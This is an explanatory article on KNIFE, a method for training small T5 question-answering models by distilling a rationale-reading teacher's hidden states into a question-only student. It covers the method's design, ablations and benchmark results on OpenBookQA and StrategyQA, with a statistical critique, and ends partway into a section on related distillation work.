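# KNIFE: Xiang Ren and colleagues on training small language models with written explanations

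## Written explanations as training data, and the problem KNIFE addressed

KNIFE, short for "Knowledge Distillation with Free-Text Rationale Bottleneck", is a method that uses written explanations to train small language models to answer questions when no explanations are provided. A teacher model reads each training question together with an explanation of its answer. A student model reads only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal states. Only the student is used after training. Chan, Zeng and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *KNIFE* and tested it on question answering. Of the six authors, Aaron Chan, Brihi Joshi and Xiang Ren worked at the University of Southern California, Zhiyuan Zeng at Tsinghua University, Hanjie Chen at the University of Virginia and Wyatt Lake at Harvard-Westlake School.

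Ren is an associate professor of computer science who directs the university's INK (Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery) Lab. The lab's stated aims include getting models to learn from human explanations and making language models more transparent and reliable, so that users have reason to trust them. Besides KNIFE, the lab's 2023 publications include PINTO, a system that reasons with machine-written explanations, and REV, which uses information theory to evaluate explanations.

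KNIFE exists in three versions. The authors posted the first as a preprint in December 2022 and presented the second, *KNIFE: Distilling Meta-Reasoning Knowledge with Free-Text Rationales*, at an ICLR 2023 workshop on trustworthy machine learning. In the workshop paper's abstract, they mention two further datasets, which they used to study how the method fails, and describe the quality of the explanations as critical. They posted a revised preprint in May 2023.

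### Rationales, hidden states and distillation

A free-text rationale is a short explanation in ordinary language of why an answer to a question is correct. Chan and colleagues give the example "What animal eats plants?" If a rabbit is among the choices, a rationale might be that rabbits are herbivores and herbivores eat plants. Earlier research used extractive rationales, which only highlight words in the input, here perhaps "eats" and "plants". Highlighting gives each input word a score, so a training procedure can compare a person's scores with the model's and penalise the difference. A free-text rationale can provide more information because it can include facts missing from the question, such as what a herbivore is. But its words don't correspond to the input words in this way, so it is less clear how to use it in training.

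KNIFE used two sizes of T5, a family of models Google built to turn an input text into an output text. They have about 220 million and 770 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. T5 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state for every token at every layer. Each hidden state also depends on the surrounding tokens, so the state for "plants" changes when a rationale follows the question. The decoder, the half that produces or scores the output, uses the encoder's states to compute hidden states for the tokens of the answer.

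A small language model first learns from large amounts of general text. Finetuning then trains it further on a particular task, and standard finetuning uses only questions and correct answers. Chan and colleagues object that answer labels show only whether the model's output was right, not whether its reasoning was, so the model may come to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Rationales, which are written explanations of the answers, are meant to supply the missing information about reasoning.

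KNIFE also uses knowledge distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a small student learns to match the probabilities that a large teacher assigns to the possible answers. Those probabilities carry more information than the label alone because they also show which wrong answers the teacher rated as more likely. A student can also learn to match the teacher's hidden states, as KNIFE's student does.

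### Earlier ways of using rationales

The most direct approach appends the rationale to the question and trains the model to output the answer from both. New questions come without rationales, however, and Chan and colleagues point out that producing a correct one already amounts to solving the problem. Without one, the model gets only the question, a kind of input it was not trained on. They blame this mismatch, which they call an input distribution shift, for the approach's low scores. In their tests, the approach scored below standard finetuning in nearly every comparison.

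A second problem with using rationales as inputs is answer leakage. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, noted that the explanations people write for question answering tend to reveal the answer outright. A model that reads them at inference time may score well only because a person has, in effect, already labelled the example. During training, leakage also rewards the model for finding the answer in the rationale, which doesn't help when there is no rationale to read.

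People still build systems this way. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, describe RAKSHAK, a classifier that sorts chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six categories, from harmless to extremist. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote rationales for 5,000 training messages, and the researchers appended each one to its message. In use, the classifier receives only the message. Karki and colleagues list this distribution shift among the paper's limitations. It was probably milder because more than 54,000 of the training messages had no rationale. The system's macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts every category equally, rose from 0.551 to 0.588 when they added the rationales along with two other changes to training, but they did not test the three separately. Their sample rationale names the correct category, which is answer leakage. They suggest distillation,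 in which the classifier would learn to match a teacher's output probabilities, as a cleaner alternative.

In self-rationalization, the rationale is part of the output instead of the input. The model reads the question and writes both an answer and a rationale, so it does the same task in training and in use. Narang, Raffel and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained T5 to do this and got explanations that often matched human ones in quality. They warned that these explanations may sound reasonable without giving the actual reasons for the prediction. A rationale written after the answer can influence it only through what the model learned in training, while one written before the answer becomes something the answer builds on, including any mistakes.

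Chan and colleagues argue against training a model to write the rationale either before or after the answer. They say that predicting the answer and writing the rationale are objectives that may conflict, especially when the generated rationale supports a different answer. A rationale can also contain invented facts that lead the model to a wrong answer, and a model that writes free text sometimes gives an answer that is not among the choices or gives none at all. Chan and colleagues attribute scores that mostly fell below those of standard finetuning to the conflict between objectives. This explanation is plausible, but lower scores alone do not establish it. Later experiments found that training a model to write the rationale after the answer can help.

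The remaining approach chains two models. The first reads the question and writes a rationale, and the second uses that rationale to answer. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe an early version in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. With generated explanations, their system correctly answered 72% of the questions in a commonsense test. It could have reached 90% if those explanations had contained everything in the human-written ones. People who saw only the generated explanations could pick the right answer 42% of the time. Some human explanations may give the answer away, so the gap between 72% and 90% may overstate how much better the human reasoning was. The gap is still consistent with Chan and colleagues' objection that a small model's rationale may omit something critical in the question, or add something irrelevant or false, and leave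 the second model to work with a flawed rationale.

These objections apply to methods for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Very large models can write usable rationales when prompted, but *KNIFE*'s workshop abstract criticizes such models as prohibitively big.

### What researchers believed in 2021

Hase and Bansal had reported similar disappointing results before KNIFE appeared. They surveyed the field in early 2021 and found that no work using natural-language explanations as training targets had improved accuracy on the task itself. Having models generate explanations before answering had not brought sustained gains either. They called it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without improving at the task. They also identified the distribution shift in an earlier system that let the model read an example's own explanation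 during training.

They proposed keeping explanations as inputs but taking them from other examples. For each question, the model retrieves explanations of similar training questions, never the question's own, and it can do the same in use. To test this, they invented a task in which each input is a row of twenty integers and the label depends on whether one integer occurs more often than another. Two numbers at the start of the row determine which pair to count, and the explanation lists the candidate pairs. With retrieved explanations, the model's accuracy passed 98%, about 37 percentage points higher than without them. A model trained without explanations on ten times as much data reached only 87%.

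On three real datasets the advantage disappeared. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, training on the full dataset gave 91.4% accuracy with retrieval and 91.1% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Retrieval gave no significant gain for any combination of dataset and training size. Hase and Bansal concluded that explanations can help only when a model can infer more from the input and explanation together than from the input alone, and that this will happen less often as models store more knowledge in their parameters. The same condition applies to KNIFE, because its teacher can pass on something extra only if it learns from the rationales.

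In their survey, attention weights, numbers inside a model that record how strongly it draws on each token, had shown more promise as training targets than sentences had. This was an encouraging precedent for KNIFE, whose targets are also a model's internal numbers, specifically its hidden states.

### Learning with privileged information

The idea of a teacher that has more information than its student predates language models of this kind. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, trace it to a method that Vladimir Vapnik published in 2006, with first experiments in 2009. Ordinary training data consist of pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label. This method uses triples (x, x*, y), where x* is extra information available only during training. In one of their examples, x is the image of a biopsy, y indicates whether the tissue is cancerous, and x* is the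 pathologist's written report. There is no time to consult a pathologist during an operation, so the final rule has to work from the image alone, but the report can help a machine find that rule during training.

Their reason comes from statistical learning theory. The bound on a learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if some rule available to the learner fits them all, but only as 1/√n if no rule does. They calculate that a guarantee requiring 320 examples in the first case requires 100,000 in the second. In the second case, the learner must estimate both the rule and how far each example deviates from it. A teacher who could state those deviations would restore the 1/n rate. No real teacher can, but a good explanation may make the deviations easier to estimate.

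Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, joined this idea to distillation. First, train a teacher to predict y from x*. Next, record the probabilities s that the teacher assigns to the possible labels of each training example. Then train a student f, which receives only x, to minimise

(1 − λ) · ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ · ℓ(s, f(x)),

where ℓ measures the mismatch between a target and a prediction, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher and how much it follows the correct labels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues considered a more obvious plan, which was to predict the report from the image and then classify with both. They set it aside because writing the report is probably harder than spotting the cancer. The same reasoning counts against chaining two language models.

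In their analysis, the benefit requires that the task be easy for the teacher given x* and that the student be able to approximate the teacher from x. A rationale that leaks the answer can meet the first condition and fail the second, because the teacher's behaviour then depends on information the student may be unable to work out from the question.

Researchers now apply the principle to much larger models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews more than two hundred works in which one model is both teacher and student. The model attempts a problem without the solution, then is shown the solution and scores its attempt token by token. One known danger is that the student learns shortcuts that depend on information it won't have in use. Another is that researchers credit the extra information with gains that come from elsewhere. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee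 Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that, in four of six comparisons, teachers that never saw the solution improved their students more than teachers that did. The teachers without the solution reasoned at length before answering while their students did not, and that difference was enough to teach the students something. Any claim that explanations help a student therefore needs a comparison with a similar teacher that had no explanations.

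In KNIFE, the question is x, the rationale is x* and the answer is y. The teacher receives both the question and the rationale, and the student learns to copy the teacher's hidden states, rather than its probabilities as in the work of Lopez-Paz and colleagues. The student receives only the question in both training and use, so its input does not shift, and it never has to generate a rationale. To get the rationale's content into states that the student can copy, KNIFE uses a bottleneck, a rule that keeps the teacher's decoder from accessing the rationale directly.

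## How the teacher and the student are trained

KNIFE trains the teacher first and then uses the finished teacher's hidden states to train the student.

One of the paper's example questions is where fog is most likely to form, with a marsh, a tundra, the plains and a desert as the options. Its rationale is that fog is condensed water vapor. This doesn't name the right option, so a model still has to identify which of the four places is damp. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how prompts affect test results, includes a language model's reasoning about the same question, in which it chose the marsh because marshes are rich in moisture.

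### How the models score an answer

Neither of KNIFE's models writes an answer of its own. Chan and colleagues instead feed each option to the decoder separately and measure how probable its tokens are according to the model. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a name that has nothing to do with KNIFE's teacher. If option yᵢ has nᵢ tokens and x is the model's input, the option's score is the average log probability of its tokens:

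ρᵢ = (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ log P(token j of yᵢ | earlier tokens of yᵢ, x).

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and a score closer to 0 is better. Averaging keeps long options from scoring worse merely because they are long. For example, a one-token option with probability 0.5 scores −0.69. If an option has three tokens with probability 0.5 each, their log probabilities add up to −2.08, but the average is still −0.69.

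The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(yᵢ | x) = exp(ρᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ρₖ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marsh scores −0.5, the tundra −1.5, the plains −1.8 and the desert −2.3. The exponentials of these scores are 0.607, 0.223, 0.165 and 0.100, which add up to 1.095. Dividing each by this total gives 55%, 20%, 15% and 9%, which add up to 99% because of rounding. The model answers with the marsh because it has the highest probability.

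The teacher is trained to minimise −log P(y* | x), where y* is the correct option and x includes the rationale. This loss is 0.59 when the teacher gives the marsh a probability of 55%, and it would be 0.11 at 90%. Because the options' probabilities sum to 1, the teacher can reduce its loss either by raising the marsh's score or by lowering the others.

*PINTO* (2022), from the INK Lab, uses the same formula. The formula guarantees an answer from a list of options but requires that list, so KNIFE as published applies to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but not to open-ended ones.

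### The teacher and its bottleneck

A rationale affects the answer through attention, which updates one token's hidden state with a weighted average of information from other tokens. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every token can draw on every other input token through self-attention. The decoder draws on the answer tokens it has received so far, and on the input through cross-attention, which takes a weighted average of the encoder's final states. T5-Base, the smaller of KNIFE's two models, has 12 layers in each half and 768 numbers in each hidden state, while T5-Large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers.

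The teacher's encoder takes the fog question followed by its rationale and computes a state for every token. An ordinary T5 decoder could attend to all these states, but KNIFE masks the rationale's states in cross-attention. This bottleneck leaves the decoder with only the question's states.

The mask does not affect self-attention in the encoder, so the state for "fog" can still take in information from "water" and "vapor" in the rationale. The decoder can then use that state when it scores "a marsh". The rationale can influence the answer only in this way. If information about water vapor helps the teacher choose the marsh, training reduces the loss by moving that information into the question's states. The example is simplified, because the procedure does not specify which question tokens should take in which part of the rationale.

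The mask determines the path that information from the rationale can take, but the answer loss trains the teacher to use that path. If the teacher could answer just as well without the rationale, the loss would not train it to move any of that information. The teacher reads the same rationale whichever option its decoder is scoring. Chan and colleagues therefore describe its task as judging how compatible each option is with the reasoning in the rationale, and they assume that only the correct option is compatible.

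The teacher is masked because an unmasked teacher could leave important information in the rationale's states. Its own decoder could use that information, but the student has no rationale tokens to match with those states and would never receive it. Chan and colleagues reject giving the trained teacher only the question when computing the states for the student to copy, because this would cause the same input distribution shift that KNIFE is meant to avoid.

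### What the student learns to match

The student receives only the fog question. The teacher's input begins with the same tokens, so each of the student's encoder states has a counterpart in the teacher. Both decoders receive the same option tokens, so their states also pair up.

KNIFE compares each pair by mean squared error (MSE): it subtracts one vector from the other, squares the differences and averages them. It compares only the states at the top layer of each half. For a question of n tokens, the encoder loss is

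L_In = (1/n) · Σⱼ MSE(sⱼ, tⱼ),

where sⱼ and tⱼ are the student's and the teacher's encoder states for token j. The decoder loss is

L_Out = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ MSE(uᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ),

where uᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the student's and the teacher's decoder states for token j of option i, and N is the number of tokens in all the options together. The wrong options count too, so the student also learns how the teacher processes "a desert".

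Real states have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the teacher's state for "fog" is (0.9, 0.2) and the student's is (0.5, 0.4). The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, and their squares are 0.16 and 0.04, so the error for this token is the average of the squares, 0.10. If the question has only one other token, with an error of 0.02, L_In is the average of the two errors, 0.06. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce L_In.

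The method has three variants. KNIFE (In) trains the student with only the encoder loss, KNIFE (Out) uses only the decoder loss, and KNIFE (In+Out), the default, adds the two with equal weight. None of them includes the answer loss, so the student learns about the correct answers only through the teacher's states. This corresponds to setting λ to 1 in the formula from Lopez-Paz and colleagues, where the student relies entirely on imitation.

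The student can't be expected to match the teacher perfectly on new questions, because the teacher's states depend on a rationale that the student doesn't have. When the same input has several possible targets, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. If people could explain the fog question in several ways, the ideal student would predict the average of the teacher's states over those explanations. In training, however, each question has only one rationale, and a student could memorise the states that go with it.

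Each rationale explains only one question, but Chan and colleagues argue that a large set of rationales together conveys how to solve the task in general, and that the student can learn this from the teacher's states rather than only memorising. The loss functions do not guarantee this, so whether the student has learned something general has to be judged by its scores on unseen questions.

### Starting weights and models of different sizes

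When the two models are the same size, the student starts as a copy of the trained teacher. The only difference is that the student isn't given the rationale, so the initial gap between their states comes from its absence. Training then teaches the student to make up for the missing text.

The student also keeps the teacher's output head, the final component of T5, which converts a decoder state into probabilities for the next token. If the student's decoder states were identical to the teacher's, the student would therefore give each option the same score as the teacher does. Matching decoder states is thus an indirect way of matching the teacher's answers.

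Chan and colleagues also paired a T5-Large teacher with a T5-Base student. Each student state has 768 numbers and each teacher state has 1,024, so one can't be subtracted from the other until they are the same size. To match them, the researchers added linear projection layers, trained along with the student, that turn each student state into 1,024 weighted sums of its numbers. With this pairing, the student can't start as a copy of the teacher, which mattered for KNIFE (In).

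### Testing the bottleneck and the answer loss

Chan and colleagues tested these choices on two datasets. OpenBookQA has four-option questions modelled on science exams, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of inference. The table gives T5-Base's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, with OpenBookQA before the slash and StrategyQA after it. The teacher always trains with the answer loss, so the last column applies only to students.

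| Model | Default design | Bottleneck removed | Answer loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.80 / 66.20 | 73.40 / 67.47 | – |
| KNIFE (In) | 60.00 / 61.39 | 58.67 / 49.77 | 59.73 / 56.31 |
| KNIFE (Out) | 62.27 / 59.05 | 62.20 / 59.92 | 58.53 / 58.65 |
| KNIFE (In+Out) | 61.53 / 60.45 | 58.47 / 56.91 | 60.40 / 59.32 |

The teacher is scored on test questions with rationales supplied, so its scores are a ceiling for the students and could not be reached in actual use. The bottleneck makes little difference to these scores, including for T5-Large, whose teacher scored 80.93 and 81.83 with it and 83.00 and 80.23 without it. The masked T5-Base teacher still beats standard finetuning by about 16 points on OpenBookQA and 7 points on StrategyQA. Since the mask lets the rationale reach the decoder only through the question's states, this is good evidence that useful content moves into those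 states.

Even with rationales, the T5-Base teacher gets about a quarter of the OpenBookQA questions and a third of the StrategyQA questions wrong. Chan and colleagues take the teachers' imperfect scores as a sign that the rationales do not leak the answers. This is weak evidence, because some of the T5-Base teacher's errors probably come from its own limits. With the same kind of rationales, the T5-Large teacher scored almost 16 points higher on StrategyQA. Some of the rationales could also leak the answers even if the average score is imperfect.

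The bottleneck matters for the students only when training matches encoder states. Without it, KNIFE (In+Out) scored about three points lower on each dataset and KNIFE (In) fell to the level of guessing on StrategyQA, while KNIFE (Out) barely changed.

The design suggests that this is because an unmasked teacher can leave the rationale's content in the rationale's states, where a student that copies only the question's states may miss it. KNIFE (In) has another problem. Its encoder loss doesn't change the decoder, so the student keeps the teacher's decoder, which learned without the bottleneck to use rationale states that the student doesn't have. KNIFE (Out) instead copies decoder states, which reflect the rationale whether its content reached the decoder directly or through the question's states. The student's encoder can learn its own way of producing them.

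The evidence that the bottleneck helps is mixed, though. With T5-Large, removing it lowered KNIFE (In) from 66.20 to 65.60 on OpenBookQA and from 62.66 to 60.12 on StrategyQA, but both drops are within the variation between runs. With T5-Base, KNIFE (Out) without a bottleneck did about as well as the default KNIFE (In+Out) with one, so the bottleneck is optional for a student that matches only decoder states.

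Adding the answer loss lowered the average in all six comparisons. The drop was 5.1 points for KNIFE (In) on StrategyQA and 3.7 for KNIFE (Out) on OpenBookQA, but at most a little over a point in the other four. Chan and colleagues suggest that the teacher's reasoning sometimes conflicts with the correct answer, and that a student trained on both learns a poor compromise. The answer labels may also bring back the accidental patterns that the authors blame for the weaknesses of standard finetuning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the smaller drops may be chance.

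When the teacher was T5-Large and the student T5-Base, KNIFE (In) scored only 31.13 on OpenBookQA, where guessing would give 25. KNIFE (In) uses only the encoder loss, which doesn't train the decoder. A student the same size as the teacher can rely on the decoder it copied from the teacher, but this smaller student's decoder had never learned the task. KNIFE (Out) scored 55.60 and KNIFE (In+Out) 60.93, so the encoder loss helped when the decoder was also trained.

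That 60.93 is slightly below the 61.53 that the same student reached with a T5-Base teacher, even though the larger teacher was 7 points more accurate. Chan and colleagues suspect that the projection layers lose information. They might be right, because a linear projection from 768 numbers to 1,024 can produce only some of the possible 1,024-number vectors, so the student can't match every distinction in the teacher's states. But the student also lost the advantage of starting as a copy of its teacher, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

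### Models without cross-attention

KNIFE's bottleneck depends on the model having a separate encoder and decoder. Many language models have only a decoder, which processes the question, any added text and the answer as one sequence, so they have no cross-attention to mask. Chan and colleagues tested KNIFE only on T5, so any account of what it would need in a decoder-only model is inference.

The order of the texts would be the most immediate problem. As *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* explains, a decoder-only model normally uses a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the rationale followed the question, as it does in KNIFE, the question's states could not contain any information from the rationale. The rationale would have to come first, or the model would need a different mask that let all the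 tokens before the answer attend to one another. Either way, an additional mask would have to stop the answer's tokens from attending directly to the rationale.

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) showed in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* that masks of this kind can work. They inserted special "gist" tokens after an instruction and prevented all later tokens from attending to the instruction itself, so the model had to carry the instruction's content in the states of the gist tokens. They applied this to LLaMA-7B, a decoder-only model, and to an 11-billion-parameter T5, where they also masked cross-attention. ChatGPT compared the outputs with those of a model that had full access to the instruction, with 50% meaning equal quality. LLaMA-7B with a single gist token scored 49.7% on new instructions from the same collection as the training data, and 45.8% on instructions written by people,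 which differed more from that data. A model that never received the instruction scored 25.4% on the first set.

The choice of layer would have to change too. T5's decoder uses the encoder's top-layer states, so those are sensible targets for the student. In a decoder-only model, the answer tokens' states at each layer are computed from the question's states in the layer below, so matching only the question's top-layer states would train the student on vectors that its answer doesn't use directly. A decoder-only KNIFE (In) would probably need to match states at several lower layers.

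KNIFE (Out) would be easier to adapt to a decoder-only model. In T5-Base, it worked as well without the bottleneck as with it, so in a decoder-only version the teacher could attend to the rationale freely, and the student could be trained to match only the top-layer states of the answer's tokens.

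## Question-answering scores

KNIFE's student model beat standard finetuning by 1.4 to 6.2 percentage points on both OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, with both sizes of T5. Its lead over the strongest other methods was usually smaller, and in one case almost zero.

### The two datasets

In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) modelled OpenBookQA on open-book science exams. One question asks which would let the most heat through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. The question's writer started from the fact that metal conducts heat, and anyone answering also has to know that steel is a metal. The dataset has 5,957 questions based on 1,326 such facts, and each training question comes with its fact as a partial explanation. KNIFE's rationale about fog and water vapor appears to be a fact of this kind.

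The test set has 500 questions. Guessing scores 25%, and people score about 92%. A question entered the dataset only if two simple programs failed to answer it and at least four out of five people succeeded. Mihaylov and colleagues still reached 48% with simple trained models, including one that received only the answer options and rated how plausible each was. A model can therefore score well above 25% by using patterns in the options.

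*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. To answer the title question, a model has to infer that it needs to compare when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. The question writers also listed the facts each answer depends on. People with access to Wikipedia scored 87%.

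Random guessing would score 50% on StrategyQA, and always answering "no" scores 53.9% on the official test set because "no" is slightly more common than "yes". Training on StrategyQA alone may not improve on that. Geva and colleagues finetuned the language model RoBERTa on StrategyQA with retrieved Wikipedia passages and got 53.6%. When they trained it on three other question sets before StrategyQA, it scored 63.6%.

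KNIFE uses the split from *PINTO*, which tests on the official development set because the official test answers weren't public. KNIFE's test set seems to have had 499 questions, compared with 490 in the official test set. Three training runs, each tested on 499 questions, would give 1,497 answers, and the published averages match whole numbers of correct answers. For example, 60.45% is 905 out of 1,497.

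### Results with all the training data

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. "KNIFE" refers to the default version, KNIFE (In+Out). The last two columns show results with rationales written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter language model. The best rival is the highest-scoring of the six other training methods in that comparison.

| Model and dataset | Standard finetuning | KNIFE, human rationales | KNIFE, GPT-NeoX rationales | Best rival, GPT-NeoX rationales |
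|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, OpenBookQA | 57.93 | 61.53 | 61.53 | 59.80 |
| T5-Base, StrategyQA | 59.05 | 60.45 | 61.92 | 60.39 |
| T5-Large, OpenBookQA | 65.60 | 68.73 | 68.73 | 66.87 |
| T5-Large, StrategyQA | 57.58 | 63.79 | 63.99 | 59.99 |

The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so its advantage might come from the teacher's weights rather than from matching the teacher's states. Chan and colleagues checked this by finetuning the trained teacher on questions and answers alone. In the first version of the paper, this control scored 58.33 on OpenBookQA with T5-Base and 65.67 with T5-Large. These scores are barely better than standard finetuning and about three points below KNIFE, so the matching itself seems to help on OpenBookQA.

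On StrategyQA, the control scored 57.25 with T5-Base, below standard finetuning, but 61.72 with T5-Large. The teacher's weights could therefore account for most of KNIFE's 6.2-point gain with T5-Large. T5-Large scored 63.66 when trained to write the human rationale before its answer, 0.13 points below KNIFE. That gap is two correct answers over three runs, 953 against 955.

The 6.2-point gain also looks large because standard finetuning did unusually badly. It gave T5-Large a lower score on StrategyQA than T5-Base, although T5-Large has more than three times as many parameters. Chan and colleagues tried eight learning rates, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. Several other ways of using rationales also raised T5-Large well above its standard finetuning score of 57.58, and KNIFE was only slightly better than the best of them.

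KNIFE did about as well with rationales written by GPT-NeoX as with human ones, which matters because paying people to write explanations is expensive. For T5-Base on OpenBookQA, the two results are identical, including the standard deviation of 0.76, so one may be a copy of the other. The other scores still support the conclusion. With GPT-NeoX's rationales, KNIFE beat the best competing method in all four comparisons, by 4.0 points for T5-Large on StrategyQA and by 1.5 to 1.9 points in the other three.

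Writing the rationale first had almost matched KNIFE on that last test, but its score fell from 63.66 with human rationales to 55.58 with GPT-NeoX's, while KNIFE's changed by only 0.2. Poor examples may hurt a student model more when it has to write rationales. KNIFE's robustness is a better argument for it than its lead in any single comparison.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Chan and colleagues report the standard deviation over three training runs. This measures how much the score varies when only the random seed changes, not how much it would vary with a different set of test questions.

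When a model with true accuracy p is tested on n randomly chosen questions, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. Repeating the training doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same test questions.

On StrategyQA, T5-Base scored 60.45 with KNIFE (standard deviation 0.31) and 59.05 with standard finetuning (standard deviation 0.23). The gain of 1.4 points is large compared with those standard deviations, but it amounts to only seven more correct answers per run out of 499, and a slightly different set of questions could easily have reversed it.

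Standard deviations from three runs are also unreliable. *PINTO*, which averages over four runs, reports a similar accuracy for standard finetuning of T5-Base on StrategyQA (58.12), but a standard deviation of 2.53, eleven times as large as the one in *KNIFE*.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the sampling error, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that exactly one of the two models gets right. The published averages aren't enough to calculate d, but 20% would give a standard error of 2.0 points and 30% would give 2.4.

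By that estimate, the 3.6-point gain for T5-Base on OpenBookQA is 1.5 to 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two. The 3.1-point gain for T5-Large falls slightly further short. Only the 6.2-point gain on StrategyQA exceeds the threshold, and the baseline there was weak.

KNIFE beat standard finetuning in all four comparisons. Together these results are more persuasive than any one alone, because a useless method would need some luck to win all four. But they are not independent, since both model sizes were tested on the same questions. It is reasonable to conclude that KNIFE improves on standard finetuning by two or three points. Its lead over the best rival is less certain, although that comparison favours the rival, which was picked as the best of six after seeing the scores and may have been lucky.

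### A baseline that changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, T5-Base scored 39.40 on OpenBookQA and 0.87 on StrategyQA when it wrote the rationale before the answer. In the revised version the same baseline scored 55.53 and 58.65.

A score of 0.87% is 13 correct answers out of 1,497. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, and a model could hardly get 99% wrong unless it knew the correct answers, so nearly all of the baseline's outputs must have lacked a usable answer. Chan and colleagues gave the same explanation. The baseline generated its output freely, one token at a time, and having to write a rationale of variable length first made it more likely to never produce an answer. KNIFE and standard finetuning avoid this problem because they only score the listed options.

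The first comparison therefore mainly tested whether the model could finish its output in the right format. The researchers don't say what changed in the revised version, but such a large jump suggests that they altered how the model produced its answer or how they extracted it. T5-Large's score on StrategyQA rose even more, from 0.80 to 63.66, which is nearly equal to KNIFE's.

Chan and colleagues had concluded from the first set of scores that existing ways of learning from rationales were ineffective. The corrected scores affect that argument. Writing the rationale first is still slightly worse than standard finetuning for T5-Base, by 2.4 points on OpenBookQA and 0.4 on StrategyQA, but it is about six points better for T5-Large on StrategyQA.

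### Training on a tenth of the data

Explanations ought to help most when there are few training examples. To test this, Chan and colleagues trained T5-Base on 10% of OpenBookQA's training questions, or about 500. Standard finetuning scored 44.87 and KNIFE scored 47.47, a gain of 2.6 points. KNIFE (Out) scored slightly higher, at 48.13.

The revised paper added a comparison method that appends the rationale to the question but randomly leaves it out for some training examples, so the model also practises answering without one. This method scored 47.00, reducing KNIFE's lead to half a point, or about two questions per run. Appending the rationale every time scored only 44.80. In this test, a much simpler method with no separate teacher or bottleneck therefore provided most of the benefit.

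The simpler method scored lower than KNIFE on the full training sets. With GPT-NeoX's rationales, the gap was 3.0 points on OpenBookQA and 1.5 on StrategyQA for T5-Base, and 1.9 and 4.1 for T5-Large. The gap did not grow with less training data, at least on the one dataset and model size the researchers tested.

### Larger models and newer small ones

The revised paper also lists scores for two larger models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-NeoX scored 33.80 on OpenBookQA and 55.31 on StrategyQA, well below the T5-Base student that learned from GPT-NeoX's rationales. The student had the advantage of training on thousands of questions, while GPT-NeoX had only a few worked examples in its prompt. *PINTO*, which reports the same two scores, used seven examples per dataset.

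GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) scored 86.40 and 66.53, above every KNIFE student. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) reports the same 86.4 on OpenBookQA for a different version of GPT-3, using a majority vote over several attempts. That version scored 71.8 with a single written attempt, so the GPT-3 figure depends heavily on how researchers use the model.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Developers today train small models on far more text than T5 was trained on, and teach them to follow instructions and reason before anyone finetunes them for a particular task, so a teacher model has less to add. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning written by other models.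 In most configurations, the Qwen2.5 models scored lower after this training than before it.

Kajitsuka and colleagues got better results on tasks where the teachers scored more than 30 points higher than the students. Training then helped consistently on 11 of 15 tasks with one pair of teachers and on 10 with another. These results don't apply directly to KNIFE, because their students learned to write reasoning, whereas KNIFE's student learns to match hidden states. But they suggest that a modern test of KNIFE should include the student's score before any finetuning, and that gains on T5 are weak evidence of gains on current models.

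### Students that write their reasoning

Ren also worked with Li and colleagues on a method that, unlike KNIFE, has the small model write out its reasoning. They used GPT-3 to write 30 rationales for each training question and discarded those that led to a wrong answer. They then trained OPT-1.3B, a decoder-only model with 1.3 billion parameters, to write a rationale followed by an answer.

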